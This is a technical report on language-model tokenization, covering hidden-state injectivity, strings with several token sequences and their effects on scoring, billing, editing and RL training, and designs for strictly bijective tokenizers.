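A transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, converts a token sequence into long lists of numbers called hidden states and computes the probabilities for the next token from the state at the last position. Several of its operations, taken alone, can map different inputs to the same output, so the model might treat two texts as identical even if the tokenizer keeps them apart. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2026) proves that, with probability one, any two different token sequences up to some maximum length have different states at the last position. The proof applies to models that start from random parameters and are trained for any finite number of steps of gradient descent, the standard training method, with step sizes between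 0 and 1.

The proof has five steps.

1. Choose two different token sequences, and let h(θ) be the squared distance between their last states when the model has parameters θ. The model consists of very smooth functions, which mathematicians call real-analytic, so h is real-analytic too.
2. A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set without volume, much as a curve drawn on paper has no area.
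3. h is not zero everywhere. One can set the parameters by hand so that the last state carries information about the first token at which the two sequences differ.
4. Random starting parameters therefore have probability zero of making the two states equal. There are only finitely many pairs of sequences, so the same holds for all pairs at once.
5. A training step can stretch or bend the space of parameters, but it can't flatten a region that has volume into a set that has none. Training therefore keeps the probability of a collision at zero.

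The theorem allows deliberately built exceptions, such as giving two tokens exactly the same parameters. It also assumes exact real numbers, whereas computers round. Nikolaou and colleagues therefore searched for collisions in trained models. They compared the last states for 100,000 texts, about five billion pairs, and found no collisions. They then took the ten texts whose states were closest together, appended every token in the vocabulary to each, compared more than 343 billion pairs per model, and again found none.

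Coarser rounding of hidden states can produce collisions. In *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, von Strauss (2025) found no collisions in Llama 3 and Qwen models at full precision or with hidden states rounded to 8 bits, but found a small number at 4 bits. Nikolaou and colleagues had found none in models rounded to 4 bits, but they rounded the parameters, not the states. A model with rounded parameters can still produce states that differ slightly, and rounding those states can make them equal.

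Nikolaou and colleagues also use the result to recover inputs from hidden states. Their algorithm, SipIt, takes the hidden states at every position of one layer and works from left to right, trying candidate tokens at each position until one produces the observed state. It recovered all 100 test inputs to GPT-2 exactly, in 28 seconds on average. Ten of these inputs were random token sequences, which are unlikely to be canonical, so the states preserved the exact tokens and not just the text they decode to.

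According to the theorem, different token sequences have different hidden states. An exact tokenizer also gives different strings different tokens, so the last hidden state determines the text. Nikolaou and colleagues conclude that any system that stores hidden states is in effect storing what its users wrote. But if a tokenizer gives "10²" and "102" the same tokens, they also have the same hidden states, and SipIt would recover those tokens without revealing which string the user typed.

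The theorem also applies to differences that a user would want the model to ignore. A transformer almost surely gives different states to the token sequences ["n", "est"] and ["ne", "s", "t"], although both spell "nest". The proof sets no minimum size for the difference between states, so it does not establish whether the model's answers would change noticeably.

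## What it costs when one string has several token sequences

A model can generate "nest" as "n", "est" or as "ne", "s", "t", but a user sees the same word either way. Software that scores texts, bills customers or trains models often treats each text as having only one token sequence, which causes errors even without an attack.

### A string's probability is a sum

Let P(t) be the probability that a model generates exactly the token sequence t and then stops. The model can produce a string s through any sequence that decodes to s, so the probability of the string is

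p(s) = Σ P(t), summed over all t with κ(t) = s.

In practice, researchers usually compute a single term of this sum, P(τ(s)), the probability of the canonical sequence.

The other terms are never zero because the model's last step is a function called the softmax, which turns the score zᵢ of each token i in the vocabulary into a probability, exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ). Exponentials are always positive, so even a token with a very low score keeps some probability. P(t) is a product of these probabilities, so it is positive too. Training lowers the scores of continuations that never occur but can't bring their probabilities to zero. As Vieira, Liu and colleagues point out, the canonical probabilities of all strings therefore add up to less than 1.

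The tokenizer with the tokens "a", "b" and "ab" shows how the error grows. Suppose a model always gives "ab" a probability of 0.4, and gives "a", "b" and stopping a probability of 0.2 each. The string "abab" has four token sequences.

| Sequence | Probability |
|---|---|
| ab ab | 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.032 |
| ab a b | 0.4 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.0032 |
| a b ab | 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.0032 |
| a b a b | 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.00032 |

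The total is 0.03872, and the canonical sequence in the first row accounts for 83 percent of it. For the string ab, the canonical share is 91 percent. Each further ab multiplies the share by 0.91, so it falls to about 10 percent at 24 repetitions, although the canonical sequence is still more probable than any other single sequence.

For "Hello, world", GPT-2 also puts most of the probability on the canonical sequence. But in a test on Wikipedia text with four other models, Vieira, LeBrun and colleagues found that the most probable sequence was often not the canonical one. Length alone can't explain this, because in the example above the canonical sequence remains the most probable at any length. Somewhere in the text, the models must have given a higher probability to a split that the encoder never returns than to the canonical one.

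A low share matters less when measured in bits. A share of 10 percent, for example, adds only log₂(1/0.1) ≈ 3.3 bits to the score of the whole text. *How Far Does Lossless Re-tokenization Move an RLVR Update?* (Dong and Qin, 2026) cites an earlier finding that summing over sequences usually improves the log-likelihood by less than half a percent. Vieira, LeBrun and colleagues measured a much larger effect on 4,000 bytes of Wikipedia text. The table gives bits per byte, where lower is better.

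| Model | Canonical sequence only | Approximate sum |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.76 | 0.64 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.66 | 0.53 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.93 | 0.76 |
| phi-4 | 0.68 | 0.56 |

These reductions of 16 to 19 percent are hard to reconcile with the earlier finding, and 4,000 bytes is a small sample, so the typical size of the error remains uncertain.

Long texts have too many token sequences for an exact sum, so Vieira, LeBrun and colleagues approximate it by keeping only the most probable candidates as they move through the text. Llama-3.1-8B processed about 36 bytes per second with two candidates and about three bytes per second with 128, but the extra candidates hardly changed the result.

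A strict bijection removes the problem because the sum over a string's token sequences then has only one term. Allowing only canonical sequences also works if the software sets the probability of every other sequence to zero and rescales the rest. Researchers now score only the canonical sequence without doing this, which leaves out the probability the model assigns to the string's other sequences.

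A related problem appears when a prompt ends partway through a token. Given a proverb up to "In the kingdom of the blind, the", GPT-2 continues with the token " one" with probability 0.98. If the user types a trailing space, the encoder makes it a separate token, and the probability of "one" falls to 0.0000005, because the space and the word were a single token in the training data. GPT-2 writes "ills of the world" instead. A rule that permits only canonical sequences would make this case worse, because it would forbid the space token followed by "one". Vieira, LeBrun and colleagues solve the problem by considering every token sequence whose text begins with the prompt, including those whose last token runs past the end of the prompt. For the prompt "Hello, worl", there are 36,608 such sequences. A single-byte tokenizer doesn't have this problem, because a space is always its own token.

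### The same text at different prices

Most companies that sell access to language models charge by the token, so two customers can pay different amounts for the same text. Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2025), in *Tokenization Multiplicity Leads to Arbitrary Price Variation in LLM-as-a-service*, measured how often this happens. They tested models from the GPT, Gemini, Claude, Llama and Qwen families on translating, spell-checking and rephrasing short Wikipedia texts, because these tasks often produce the same output more than once. For each task and language, they wrote 100 prompts and ran each one 100 times, changing only the random seed. They looked for outputs with identical text but different token counts.

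In one example, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct translated a sentence about a Brazilian river into German. One run used 26 tokens and another used 28 for the same translation, because the model split "südöstlichen" ("southeastern") and "Brasilien" differently. At a fixed price per token, the second run would cost the customer 7.7 percent more.

In German, such pairs occurred in at least one task for every model except Gemini. When prices differed, the most expensive version cost up to 15 percent more than the cheapest. Other languages can be worse. For an OpenAI model the paper labels gpt5m, at least 7 percent of the Turkish and Swahili prompts produced identical texts at different prices. These figures understate the ambiguity because they miss different token sequences of the same length, which cost the same.

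Chatzi and colleagues could inspect the tokens of the two open models directly. The table shows how many of these models' German outputs were not canonical.

| Task | Llama 8B | Qwen 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Translation | 6% | 18% |
| Spell-checking | 10% | 19% |
| Rephrasing | 6% | 5% |
| Math problems | 22% | 29% |

Models tend to repeat their own splits, so the differences may not average out over a long text. In longer German translations by a model labeled gpt4om, once a word had appeared in a non-canonical form, its later occurrences all kept that form in 88 percent of cases, all returned to the canonical form in 10 percent, and were mixed in the remaining 2 percent.

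A strict bijection or a canonical-only rule would give identical outputs the same token count, and so the same price under per-token billing. Charging by the character would also price identical outputs equally, without changing the tokenizer, but Chatzi and colleagues note that the provider's profit would then vary from token to token. With either kind of tokenizer, the same content could still cost more in one language than in another, depending on how well the vocabulary fits each language.

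### Edits that change the tokens but not the word

A model may also replace a word's tokens with others that spell the same word. Ayoobi, Armstrong and Mukherjee (2026), in *Say Anything but This*, call this a phantom edit. They took news articles of 100 to 600 words, put brackets around 5 percent of the words (excluding very common ones such as "the"), and told models to replace the bracketed words and leave the rest unchanged. They ran more than 11,000 trials on open models from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, with 270 million to 30 billion parameters.

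In each trial, the model replaced the word, repeated it with the same tokens, or repeated it with different tokens. The third outcome, called a phantom edit, occurred in all four model families and at all sizes, and larger models did not reliably do better. Ayoobi and colleagues sort phantom edits into eight types. The last column below shows whether the two versions have the same bytes.

| Type | Example | Same bytes? |
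|---|---|---|
| Leading space gained or lost | " February" → "February" | No |
| Space split from the word | " Saturday" → " ", "Saturday" | Yes |
| Space replaced by a line break | " However" → line break, "However" | No |
| Word split into pieces | "unbelievable" → "un", "bel", "ievable" | Yes |
| Name split differently | "Jub", "ilee" → "J", "ub", "ilee" | Yes |
| Prefix split off | "repaid" → "re", "paid" | Yes |
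| Acronym split | "HIV" → "H", "IV" | Yes |
| Final s split off | "rights" → "right", "s" | Yes |

The first and third types are not strictly ambiguity, because the text changes by a space or a line break, but they make up a large share of the total. In Gemma3-4B, 72.2 percent of the phantom edits replaced a single token with another single token. No two ordinary tokens in a vocabulary have the same bytes, so these edits must have changed the text, usually at the leading space. At most about 28 percent of this model's phantom edits can therefore come from one string having several token sequences.

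The brackets may account for many of the others. A word directly after an opening bracket gets a token without a leading space. If the model copies the word but drops the brackets, the word follows a space and gets a different token. That would count as a phantom edit if the comparison used the tokens of the bracketed text.

Ayoobi and colleagues interpret phantom edits as a failure of reasoning, in which the model treats a change of tokens as a change of word. To test this, they blocked the tokens that had appeared in phantom edits. The rate of phantom edits fell to between about 0 and 5 percent for all models, and most models also repeated fewer words with their original tokens. They conclude that the models could have found replacements all along. But blocking the tokens that spell a word makes it harder to copy, whatever the reason for copying it. The models may have failed to follow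 the instruction and happened to split the copied word differently. Models in the pricing study also split copied words differently, although nobody had asked them to replace anything.

Either a strict bijection or a canonical-only rule would rule out the six types that keep the same bytes. Neither would guarantee a correct replacement, because the model could still repeat the word with its usual tokens. A bijective tokenizer could still have separate tokens for " February" and "February", since these are different strings.

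### When a model's output goes back through the encoder

Many programs store a conversation as text and re-encode all of it at every turn. The model may then receive its earlier answers as tokens that it did not generate. *Agent Lightning v1.0* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a model generated "having" as "h" and "aving" but received it in the next prompt as "hav" and "ing".

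This causes particular trouble in reinforcement learning, where a model attempts a task many times, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the tokens of successful attempts more probable. The training program needs the exact tokens the model chose. If it receives text and encodes it again, it may adjust the probabilities of tokens that the model never chose, or, as *Miles v0.1* (2026) puts it, train on "a trajectory that never occurred". The problem is usually called retokenization drift. The team behind Agent Lightning, a training framework from Microsoft, introduced the name in *No More Retokenization Drift* (2025), a post on the blog of vLLM, a program for running language models. *T1* (2026) defines token drift as the failure of what this report calls the token round trip.

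Drift can also make training slower. An agent, which uses tools over many turns, may call its model 30 to 50 times in a single programming task. According to LMSYS's *No Token Left Behind* (2026), training on all the turns as one long sequence takes about a tenth of the computation of training on each turn separately, but this requires each new prompt to begin with exactly the tokens of the previous turn. He et al. start a new sequence whenever the tokens don't match, and only 36 percent of attempts in their programming runs stayed in a single sequence. Drift caused some of the splits, but so did agents summarizing earlier turns and handing work to other agents.

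#### How common and how harmful it is

Dong and Qin generated 2,048 answers with each of four models in three settings, one with addition problems and two with school math problems, then decoded the answers and encoded them again. With the smallest model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, the tokens changed in 4.1 percent of the answers in one school math setting and 5.2 percent in the other. For every other combination of model and setting, the figure was below 0.4 percent. At most 0.08 percent of the tokens were affected in any combination. Of the 274 places that changed, the encoder merged tokens in 201, moved a boundary in 65, and split tokens in 8. The school problems are in English, and the much higher rates that Chatzi and colleagues found in German suggest that drift may be more common in training on other languages.

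To measure the possible harm, Dong and Qin computed a model's training update on a batch of eight answers twice, once with the original tokens and once with some tokens split in two. For comparison, they also computed the update from a different batch. Splitting about one token in 25 moved the update 0.56 times as far as changing the batch did. Splitting an early token had a larger effect than splitting a late one. But even their lowest splitting rate, 3 percent of tokens, was nearly forty times the highest rate of drift they observed.

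They also trained 18 pairs of models on fixed sets of answers, splitting a tenth of the tokens for one model in each pair. The model with the original tokens finished ahead in 14 pairs. Its average lead was 1.6 percentage points, with a 95 percent interval from −1.2 to 3.8, so the average effect could be zero even at this exaggerated rate of splitting.

He and Xie report a much larger effect. They trained Qwen3-8B as a math agent, and when they did not preserve the original tokens, training collapsed before step 50. Ambiguity may not be the main reason, because the text itself can also change. LMSYS notes that Qwen3's default template, which turns a list of messages into a prompt, deletes the model's earlier reasoning when a new user message arrives. A program may also read a tool call that the model wrote without spaces and write it back with spaces after the commas and colons. The experiment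 therefore doesn't show how much of the damage came from different tokens for the same text.

#### Whether training can correct for it

Engineers often correct for small mismatches by giving some tokens more weight in training. Dong and Qin prove that no weighting can fully correct this mismatch in a simplified model that stores its probabilities in tables.

- With one token per string, all four probabilities are in one table. A training step with weight λ changes the logarithm of p(ba)/p(bb) by λ(p(bb) − p(ba)).
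- With one token per letter, the choice between ba and bb is in a separate table for strings that start with b. Training on ab never touches that table, so the ratio stays the same.

If ba and bb have different probabilities, the two results can agree only when λ = 0, which means the model learns nothing. The proof does not cover neural networks, where the same parameters affect many probabilities.

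The simpler solution is to keep the token IDs. Hugging Face's *Agentic RL* (2026) reduces this to one rule, that text decoded from tokens should never be re-encoded. *ProRL Agent* (2026) describes a system that follows this rule by passing token IDs through the whole training process and encoding only new messages, such as tool results. The IDs have to be in place from the start. He and colleagues warn that restoring the original tokens after the model has read a re-encoded prompt creates a new mismatch, because the model chose its next answer after reading the re-encoded version.

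With a strictly bijective tokenizer, decoding tokens and re-encoding the text would return the same tokens, so programs could safely store text. A canonical-only rule gives the same guarantee only if it covers the whole conversation. In the three-token example, the prompt "a" and the answer "b" are each canonical, but the encoder turns the combined string ab into the single token "ab". Dong and Qin found such merges at 19 of 8,564 boundaries between a model's text and a tool's output. Special tokens between messages prevent these merges, which can't cross them. Neither approach can restore reasoning that a template has deleted or remove spaces that a program has added to a tool call.

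## Strictly bijective schemes and the limit on building them

A program that uses single-byte tokens can decode a model's output, store it as text and encode it again without changing any tokens, but the sequences are long. Longer tokens would shorten them, but a short proof shows that the usual kind of tokenizer can't have longer tokens and keep the same guarantee.

### Why every token has to be a single byte

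Suppose a tokenizer meets three conditions.

1. It can encode every byte string.
2. Every token sequence is permitted, so any token may follow any other.
3. Its decoder is a concatenating decoder, which joins the tokens' bytes in order.

If such a tokenizer is strictly bijective, its vocabulary consists of exactly 256 tokens, one for each byte value. The proof has four steps.

1. No token is empty. Adding an empty token to a sequence would not change the decoded string, so that string would have two sequences.
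2. Every byte value has a token. Take the string that consists of the single byte x. Some token sequence decodes to it, and since no token is empty, that sequence is a single token whose only byte is x.
3. No two tokens have the same bytes, because each of them alone would be a sequence for the same string.
4. No token is longer than one byte. If a token had the bytes x₁x₂…xₖ, with k at least 2, the single-byte tokens x₁, x₂, …, xₖ from step 2 would decode to the same string.

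The theorem in this form is original to this report, but the requirement in step 2 is familiar. *Tokenisation via Convex Relaxations* (2026) defines the vocabulary to include every byte, so that every byte string has at least one split.

The result also follows from a much older theory. In *Words*, the first chapter of the textbook *Combinatorics on Words* (1983), Lothaire defines a code as a set of strings whose members never combine into the same string in two different ways. The set {a, b, ab} is not a code. Neither is {a, ab, ba}, because aba is both a + ba and ab + a. But {aa, ba, baa, bb, bba} is a code, so long tokens alone do not cause ambiguity. The theorem does not apply to this set, which fails the first condition because no combination of its members gives the string a.

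The Kraft–McMillan inequality, from coding theory, also limits what a vocabulary can contain. If each token of k bytes has a weight of 1/256ᵏ, the weights in a code add up to at most 1. The 256 single bytes weigh 1/256 each, which already makes 1, so a vocabulary can include longer tokens only if it gives up some of the single bytes.

The result also holds when strings are restricted to valid UTF-8 text. Firestone and colleagues proved that a vocabulary with any invalid token can produce invalid output, so every token must be valid text. The same four steps, applied to characters instead of bytes, then lead to one token for each of the 1,112,064 characters that UTF-8 can encode.

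A designer who wants strict bijectivity must therefore use single bytes as tokens or drop one of the three conditions. Permitting only canonical sequences drops the second condition and keeps the BPE vocabulary. This gives a bijection because every string has exactly one canonical sequence, as Vieira, Liu and colleagues proved.

### Single bytes

Moryossef, Meister and colleagues (2025), in *Back to Bytes*, accept the limit. Their UTF8Tokenizer encodes text as UTF-8 and uses each byte's value as its token ID, so a tab (byte 09) is token 9. It has no normalization, pre-tokenization or learned vocabulary, and its encoder and decoder are each one line of Python.

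Special tokens are the difficult part. Earlier byte-level tokenizers, such as that of Google's ByT5 model, add extra IDs for them, so their vocabularies have more than 256 entries. UTF8Tokenizer stays within 256 IDs by using control characters as special tokens. These characters date from the teleprinter era and rarely occur in modern text.

| Bytes | Original meaning | Use in UTF8Tokenizer |
|---|---|---|
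| 00 | Null | Padding |
| 01, 17 | Start of heading, end of transmission block | Start and end of a message |
| 02, 03 | Start of text, end of text | Start and end of the whole sequence |
| 05, 06 | Enquiry, acknowledge | Start and end of the model's reasoning |
| 1A, 1B | Substitute, escape | Start and end of a tool call |

In UTF-8, these control bytes are never part of a longer character, so software that stops at byte 03 can't mistake part of a Chinese character for the end of the text. But a user's text may itself contain byte 03, and the tokenizer gives it the same token as a real boundary. Moryossef and colleagues consider such texts rare and advise applications to escape these bytes beforehand. The mapping between bytes and tokens is one to one either way, but that doesn't prevent forged control bytes.

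As with any single-byte vocabulary, some token sequences are not valid UTF-8, and UTF8Tokenizer's decoder fails on them because it converts the bytes to characters.

A one-byte ID takes an eighth of the memory of the 64-bit integers that libraries normally use, so there is proportionally less data to copy to the graphics processor. UTF8Tokenizer was 14 times faster than ByT5's tokenizer in the same authors' benchmarks. Both savings apply only to the tokenizer, and the language model still has to process every byte.

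Moryossef and colleagues also test a change to the embedding table, which holds the vector the model uses as input for each token. Bytes with related meanings often share bits, as A (01000001) and a (01100001) do. During training, they add a learned vector to a byte's entry for each of its bits that is 1. Afterwards they store these sums in the table, so the finished model is no larger or slower.

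They trained a four-layer model on a small collection of Wikipedia articles, three times per design. The table gives perplexity, a measure of the model's uncertainty about the next byte (lower is better), and the share of bytes it predicted correctly.

| Tokenizer | Perplexity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ByT5 | 1.957 ± 0.004 | 45.1% |
| UTF8Tokenizer | 1.947 ± 0.018 | 45.1% |
| UTF8Tokenizer with bit vectors | 1.940 ± 0.014 | 45.4% |

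Moryossef and colleagues report that their design improves training, but the differences are about as large as the variation between runs. The experiment provides good evidence that the 256-ID limit does no harm, but little that it helps.

#### The cost in sequence length

*Breaking the Token Ceiling* (2026) compares models with about a billion parameters. The token-level model had a window of 2,048 tokens, while the byte-level model needed 9,216 bytes, or 4.5 times as many positions, to cover roughly the same text. Both processed about half a million units (tokens or bytes) per training step, so the byte-level model was trained on much less text for the same compute.

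The ratio is similar in Chinese. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (Hayase, Liu and colleagues, 2025) measured 4.5 characters per token for an English text collection and 1.4 for a Chinese one, using two different models' tokenizers. A Chinese character usually takes three bytes, so the Chinese tokens also averaged a little over four bytes.

In *Proxy Compression for Language Modeling*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how much this lowers performance. They trained models to write code, each on 100 billion units, either bytes or BPE tokens averaging 3.7 bytes each. A third group trained on 90 percent BPE samples and 10 percent byte samples, but used only bytes after training. The table shows the percentage of problems each model solved on its first attempt at the HumanEval-Plus programming test.

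| Training input | 0.5B | 1.5B | 4B | 7B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BPE tokens | 17.7 | 18.3 | 28.0 | 28.7 | 29.3 |
| Bytes | 15.9 | 18.3 | 22.0 | 23.8 | 24.4 |
| Mostly tokens, then only bytes | 12.2 | 20.7 | 24.4 | 26.2 | 30.5 |

At 14 billion parameters, the mixed approach removed the byte-level model's disadvantage, and a second programming test gave the same result. The approach hurt the smallest model. It also leaves token entries in the model's vocabulary, so the output is strictly bijective only if software blocks them during generation. The model still generates one unit per byte, which Zheng, Li and colleagues offset with an architecture that can predict several bytes at once.

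The limit applies to the vocabulary, not the model's internals. The byte-level models that Wang and colleagues trained have 256 vocabulary entries, compared with 49,152 for their token-level counterparts. But the byte-level models also learn vectors for common byte sequences and add these to the input, so they can recognize a frequent word as a unit even though each text still has only one possible encoding.

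### Prefix-free vocabularies

In a prefix-free vocabulary, no token is the beginning of another. For strings of a's and b's, the tokens aa, ab and b form such a vocabulary. The encoder reads from the left and outputs a token as soon as the letters complete one, so abbaab becomes ab, b, aa, b. It never has to choose between a shorter and a longer token, because a complete token can't be the start of another.

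The encoder cannot finish encoding the string ba, because after it outputs b, the remaining a is not a token. Adding "a" as an ordinary token would make aa ambiguous again. Adding it as a tail token, which may appear only at the end of a sequence, avoids the ambiguity but drops the theorem's second condition, that any token may follow any other. The table shows the result for all strings of length three, with an asterisk marking the tail token.

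| String | Tokens | String | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| aaa | aa a* | baa | b aa |
| aab | aa b | bab | b ab |
| aba | ab a* | bba | b b a* |
| abb | ab b | bbb | b b b |

These eight sequences are the only permitted ones that decode to three letters. The reason is easiest to see in a tree, which is how EPFL's lecture notes *Variable to Fixed Length Source Coding* present these vocabularies. The tokens are the leaves, where the branches end. The encoder starts at the root, follows one branch per letter, and returns to the root after reaching a leaf. When the string ends, the encoder is either at the root, with nothing left over, or at an inner point of the tree, which corresponds to exactly one tail.

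*Tunstall Code, Khodak Variations, and Random Walks* (Drmota, Reznik and Szpankowski, 2010) gives the same rule for data compression. Each piece of the string must be a dictionary entry, except that the last may be just the beginning of one. This report's own conclusion is that the rule makes a tokenizer strictly bijective, because each string follows only one path through the tree and a permitted token sequence retraces that path.

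#### How large the vocabulary has to be

The tree also determines the possible sizes. A tree for bytes starts as a root with 256 leaves. Splitting a leaf turns it into an inner point with 256 new leaves, a net gain of 255. With m inner points, counting the root, the vocabulary therefore has 1 + 255m tokens, as EPFL's notes derive for alphabets of any size. For m = 1 these are the 256 single bytes, and for m = 197 there are 50,236 tokens, close to the size of GPT-2's vocabulary. Each inner point except the root also needs a tail, which adds m − 1 entries and makes exactly 256m in total. (The count of tails is this report's own.)

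Most of these tokens are useless. To have "the" as a token, a designer must split the root, then t, then th, which produces 766 tokens: 255 single bytes, 255 pairs that start with t, and 256 triples that start with th. Most of those triples hardly ever appear in text. Once "the" is a token, "then" can't be one, and "t" and "th" can be tokens only as tails, whereas a BPE vocabulary can hold all four.

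Tunstall coding splits the most probable leaf at each step. Brian Tunstall described it in his 1967 thesis, and others found it independently. *A (Weakly) Polynomial Algorithm for AIVF Coding* (2024) illustrates it with a vocabulary of seven entries built from three letters, here named a, b and c, with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.

| Step | Vocabulary | Average letters per token |
|---|---|---|
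| Start | a, b, c | 1 |
| Split a (0.6) | aa, ab, ac, b, c | 1.6 |
| Split aa (0.36) | aaa, aab, aac, ab, ac, b, c | 1.96 |

Splitting a leaf raises the average token length by that leaf's probability, so splitting the most probable leaf gains the most. The gains soon become small. Drmota and colleagues show that, for a source in which each letter is independent of the others, the average length is about log M / H, where M is the number of tokens and H is the source's entropy, its average information per letter. If a source has four bits of entropy per byte, 65,536 tokens give an average of around four bytes. Doubling that average to eight bytes would square the number of tokens, to more than four billion. The formula leaves out the dependencies between letters in real text, so these figures only illustrate the rate of growth.

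A code need not be prefix-free. Sardinas and Patterson published a test in 1953 that decides whether any finite set of strings is a code, and Lothaire's {aa, ba, baa, bb, bba} passes even though ba is a prefix of baa. The string baaa splits into ba and aa, while baaaa splits into baa and aa, so the first token depends on whether the number of a's is odd or even. If a thousand a's follow the b, the encoder has to read them all before it can output the first token. With a prefix-free vocabulary, the encoder never has to look past the end of the current token.

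### Blocks of fixed width

The simplest prefix-free vocabulary with longer tokens cuts text into blocks of equal width. Two-byte blocks require 256² = 65,536 tokens, which is 1 + 255 × 257. Tunstall's algorithm would build the same vocabulary if every byte were equally probable. Compared with single-byte tokens, two-byte blocks halve the number of tokens needed for text in any language. Three-byte blocks would require 16.8 million tokens, about 64 times as many as Gemma 3's vocabulary.

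A string of odd length leaves one byte over. Filling the last block with a 00 byte creates a collision, because the string "a" then gets the same token as "a" followed by a real 00. Always adding a marker byte at the end of the text, and then a 00 if needed, avoids this. Different strings then get different token sequences, but no string encodes to a sequence without the marker, so the token round trip fails for such sequences unless software forbids them. A tidier option is to add 256 single-byte tail tokens, permitted only at the end, which gives a strictly bijective scheme with a vocabulary of 65,792 entries.

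Fixed blocks also don't follow the boundaries of characters and words. The character 日 is E6 97 A5 in UTF-8, so 日日 becomes the blocks E697, A5E6 and 97A5, which split the two copies of the character differently. Every English word has two tokenizations, depending on whether it starts at an odd or an even byte position, and the model has to learn both.

Language models that group bytes usually do so inside the network. Schaeffer and Koyejo list several that pool bytes into segments. *Byte Patches versus BPE at Matched Data* (2026) compares two models with 350 million parameters, one that uses fixed-size patches and one that uses a vocabulary of 8,000 BPE tokens. A vocabulary of blocks needs a separate entry for every combination of bytes, whereas a network can compute a patch's representation from the bytes it contains.

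### Numbering every string

A tokenizer can have a vocabulary of any size, with no forbidden sequences, if its decoder does more than join bytes. In this report's own example, the tokenizer lists all strings from shortest to longest, with those of equal length in alphabetical order, and lists all token sequences the same way. It then pairs the first string with the first sequence, the second with the second, and so on. Each list contains every item exactly once, so the tokenizer is strictly bijective.

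Bijective numeration gives every positive whole number exactly one form by leaving out the digit zero. Ordinary decimal numbers would not work as token sequences, because 7 and 07 are the same number. In bijective base 3, the digits are 1, 2 and 3, and 23 means 2 × 3 + 3 = 9.

For strings of two letters, let a = 1 and b = 2. The number of a string is its value in bijective base 2, so aba is 1 × 4 + 2 × 2 + 1 = 9 and abb is 10. With three tokens, named 1, 2 and 3, the strings of length three have these sequences:

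| String | Number | Tokens | String | Number | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| aaa | 7 | 2 1 | baa | 11 | 3 2 |
| aab | 8 | 2 2 | bab | 12 | 3 3 |
| aba | 9 | 2 3 | bba | 13 | 1 1 1 |
| abb | 10 | 3 1 | bbb | 14 | 1 1 2 |

Changing the last letter of aba changes both of its tokens, from 2 3 to 3 1. Token 2 stands for b when it is alone, but the sequence 2 1 stands for aaa, which contains no b. The tokens therefore have no meaning of their own, and a model could learn only what entire sequences mean.

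The scheme also doesn't shorten text much. A byte carries eight bits and a token from a vocabulary of 262,144 carries 18, so each token replaces 2.25 bytes, about half of what a BPE token covers. Common and rare strings of the same length get about the same number of tokens.

Numbering probable strings before improbable ones would give common texts short token sequences. The tokens would then resemble the output of a compression program, and an experiment by Zheng, Li and colleagues suggests that models learn little from such data. Models they trained mostly on gzip-compressed code gained nothing on ordinary bytes, unlike models trained mostly on BPE tokens. They suspect that gzip's output is too unstable, because the same code compresses differently depending on what came before it. This evidence is indirect, because the experiment tested transfer from compressed data to bytes, not models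 that use compressed data throughout.

Another of their compressors, which used a small language model to predict each byte, did transfer well. But it has collisions. Some different programs, usually ones that differ only in spacing, produce the same output.

### A byte-level interface for a BPE model

An existing BPE model can also work behind a byte-level interface without retraining. Software accepts and returns only bytes, but internally it keeps the BPE tokens and uses the model's token probabilities to compute the probability of each next byte. The interface therefore has the 256-entry vocabulary that the theorem requires.

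Encoding the prompt and adding up the probabilities of all tokens that start with a given byte gives the wrong probability for that byte when the prompt ends partway through a token, as can happen when a GPT-2 prompt ends with a space. Suppose the tokens are a, b and ab, and the model's first token is ab with probability 0.4, and a, b or the end of the text with probability 0.2 each. Assume that the model produces only canonical sequences, so b never follows a. After the token a, the next token is ab with probability 0.5, and a or the end of the text with probability 0.25 each. If a user types the letter a, the text could begin with either the token a or the token ab. The encoder returns only the token a, so the model appears to rule out b as the next letter.

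The correct calculation includes both beginnings. The text starts with the letter a with probability 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.6. The next letter is b in the 0.4 that comes from ab, so the probability of b after a is 0.4 / 0.6, or two thirds.

| What comes after the letter a | From the token a alone | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| a | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| b | 0 | 0.67 |
| End of text | 0.25 | 0.08 |

*Exact Byte-Level Probabilities from Tokenized Language Models for FIM-Tasks and Model Ensembles* (Phan, Amos and colleagues, 2024) proves the general rule that the probability that a text begins with a given prompt is the sum of the probabilities of the prompt's covers. A cover is a canonical token sequence whose text begins with the prompt and whose last token contains the prompt's last byte. The sum counts every text that begins with the prompt exactly once, because each such text has one canonical sequence, and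 cutting that sequence off after the token that contains the prompt's last byte leaves exactly one cover.

Their algorithm finds the covers by working backward from the end of the prompt. If the last token starts after byte i, the tokens before it must be what the encoder returns for the first i bytes, or the sequence would not be canonical. For each i, the algorithm encodes those bytes once and looks up all tokens that begin with the rest of the prompt. It only has to try as many positions as there are bytes in the longest token. To extend the prompt by one byte, it keeps the covers that already have that byte in the right place and adds those in which a new token starts with it, which takes a single run of the model.

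Token healing, a common shortcut, removes the prompt's last token and has the model generate a replacement that begins with the same letters. It misses some covers. In an example from Phan and colleagues, the encoder splits "yummy" into "yum|my". Token healing finds the covers "yum|my" and "yum|myu" but not "yum|m|yum", whose last token starts one letter later.

#### The overhead

Hayase and colleagues developed a faster method, ByteSampler, which relies on a property of BPE that Unigram and WordPiece lack. In BPE, a sequence is canonical if and only if every pair of neighboring tokens is canonical by itself. The sequence "ne", "s", "t" fails at its first pair, because the encoder turns "nes" into "n" and "es".

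ByteSampler stores the covers as a tree, with a trunk of tokens that are certain and a few branches at the end. For each new byte, it takes the branches that end just before that byte and adds every token that may follow. It then removes the branches that don't match the byte and moves any token that has become certain into the trunk. In BPE, only text within a fixed distance after a token can affect it, so the branches stay short and the work per byte doesn't grow with the length of the text.

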